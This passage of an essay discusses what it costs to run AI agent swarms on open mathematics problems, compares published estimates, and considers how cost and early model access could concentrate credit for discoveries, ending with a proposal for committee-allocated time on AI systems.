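These are rough estimates. Nobody outside the companies knows what it costs to run their unreleased models, and the first two figures leave out the text that the agents read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions $15 million for Navier–Stokes, but that matches Willison's estimate for all the problems OpenAI attempted. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's figure for the ten problems as a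 total, whereas Willison (2026) gives it as the cost of each. Willison also notes that OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

If important discoveries need swarms the size of OpenAI's, they will be made mostly by groups that can spend millions of dollars on one problem. A university department could have the best idea and still not be the first to get the result, as may have happened to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Publication counts would change less, because few groups could afford many such results.

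A capable single agent would spread the ability to make discoveries more evenly. The Purdue researchers ran their agents on subscriptions costing $800 a month. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems in an ordinary chat window. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. But cheap agents would do more damage to publication counts and thesis problems, because anybody could use them. Twenty people might prove the same theorem on the same day, which would make being first mean very little.

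Access to the model also matters as much as the price of running it. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model behind the October results, and at three hours per result, OpenAI could work through thousands of problems before anyone else had access. A few months' head start with a strong single agent could therefore concentrate credit almost as much as a swarm could.

Astronomers have long shared expensive telescopes by applying to a committee for time on them. Mathematicians could apply for time on a swarm in the same way, and whoever proposed the question could then get part of the credit for the result. This would require a company to offer the committee its newest model before trying all the famous problems itself.
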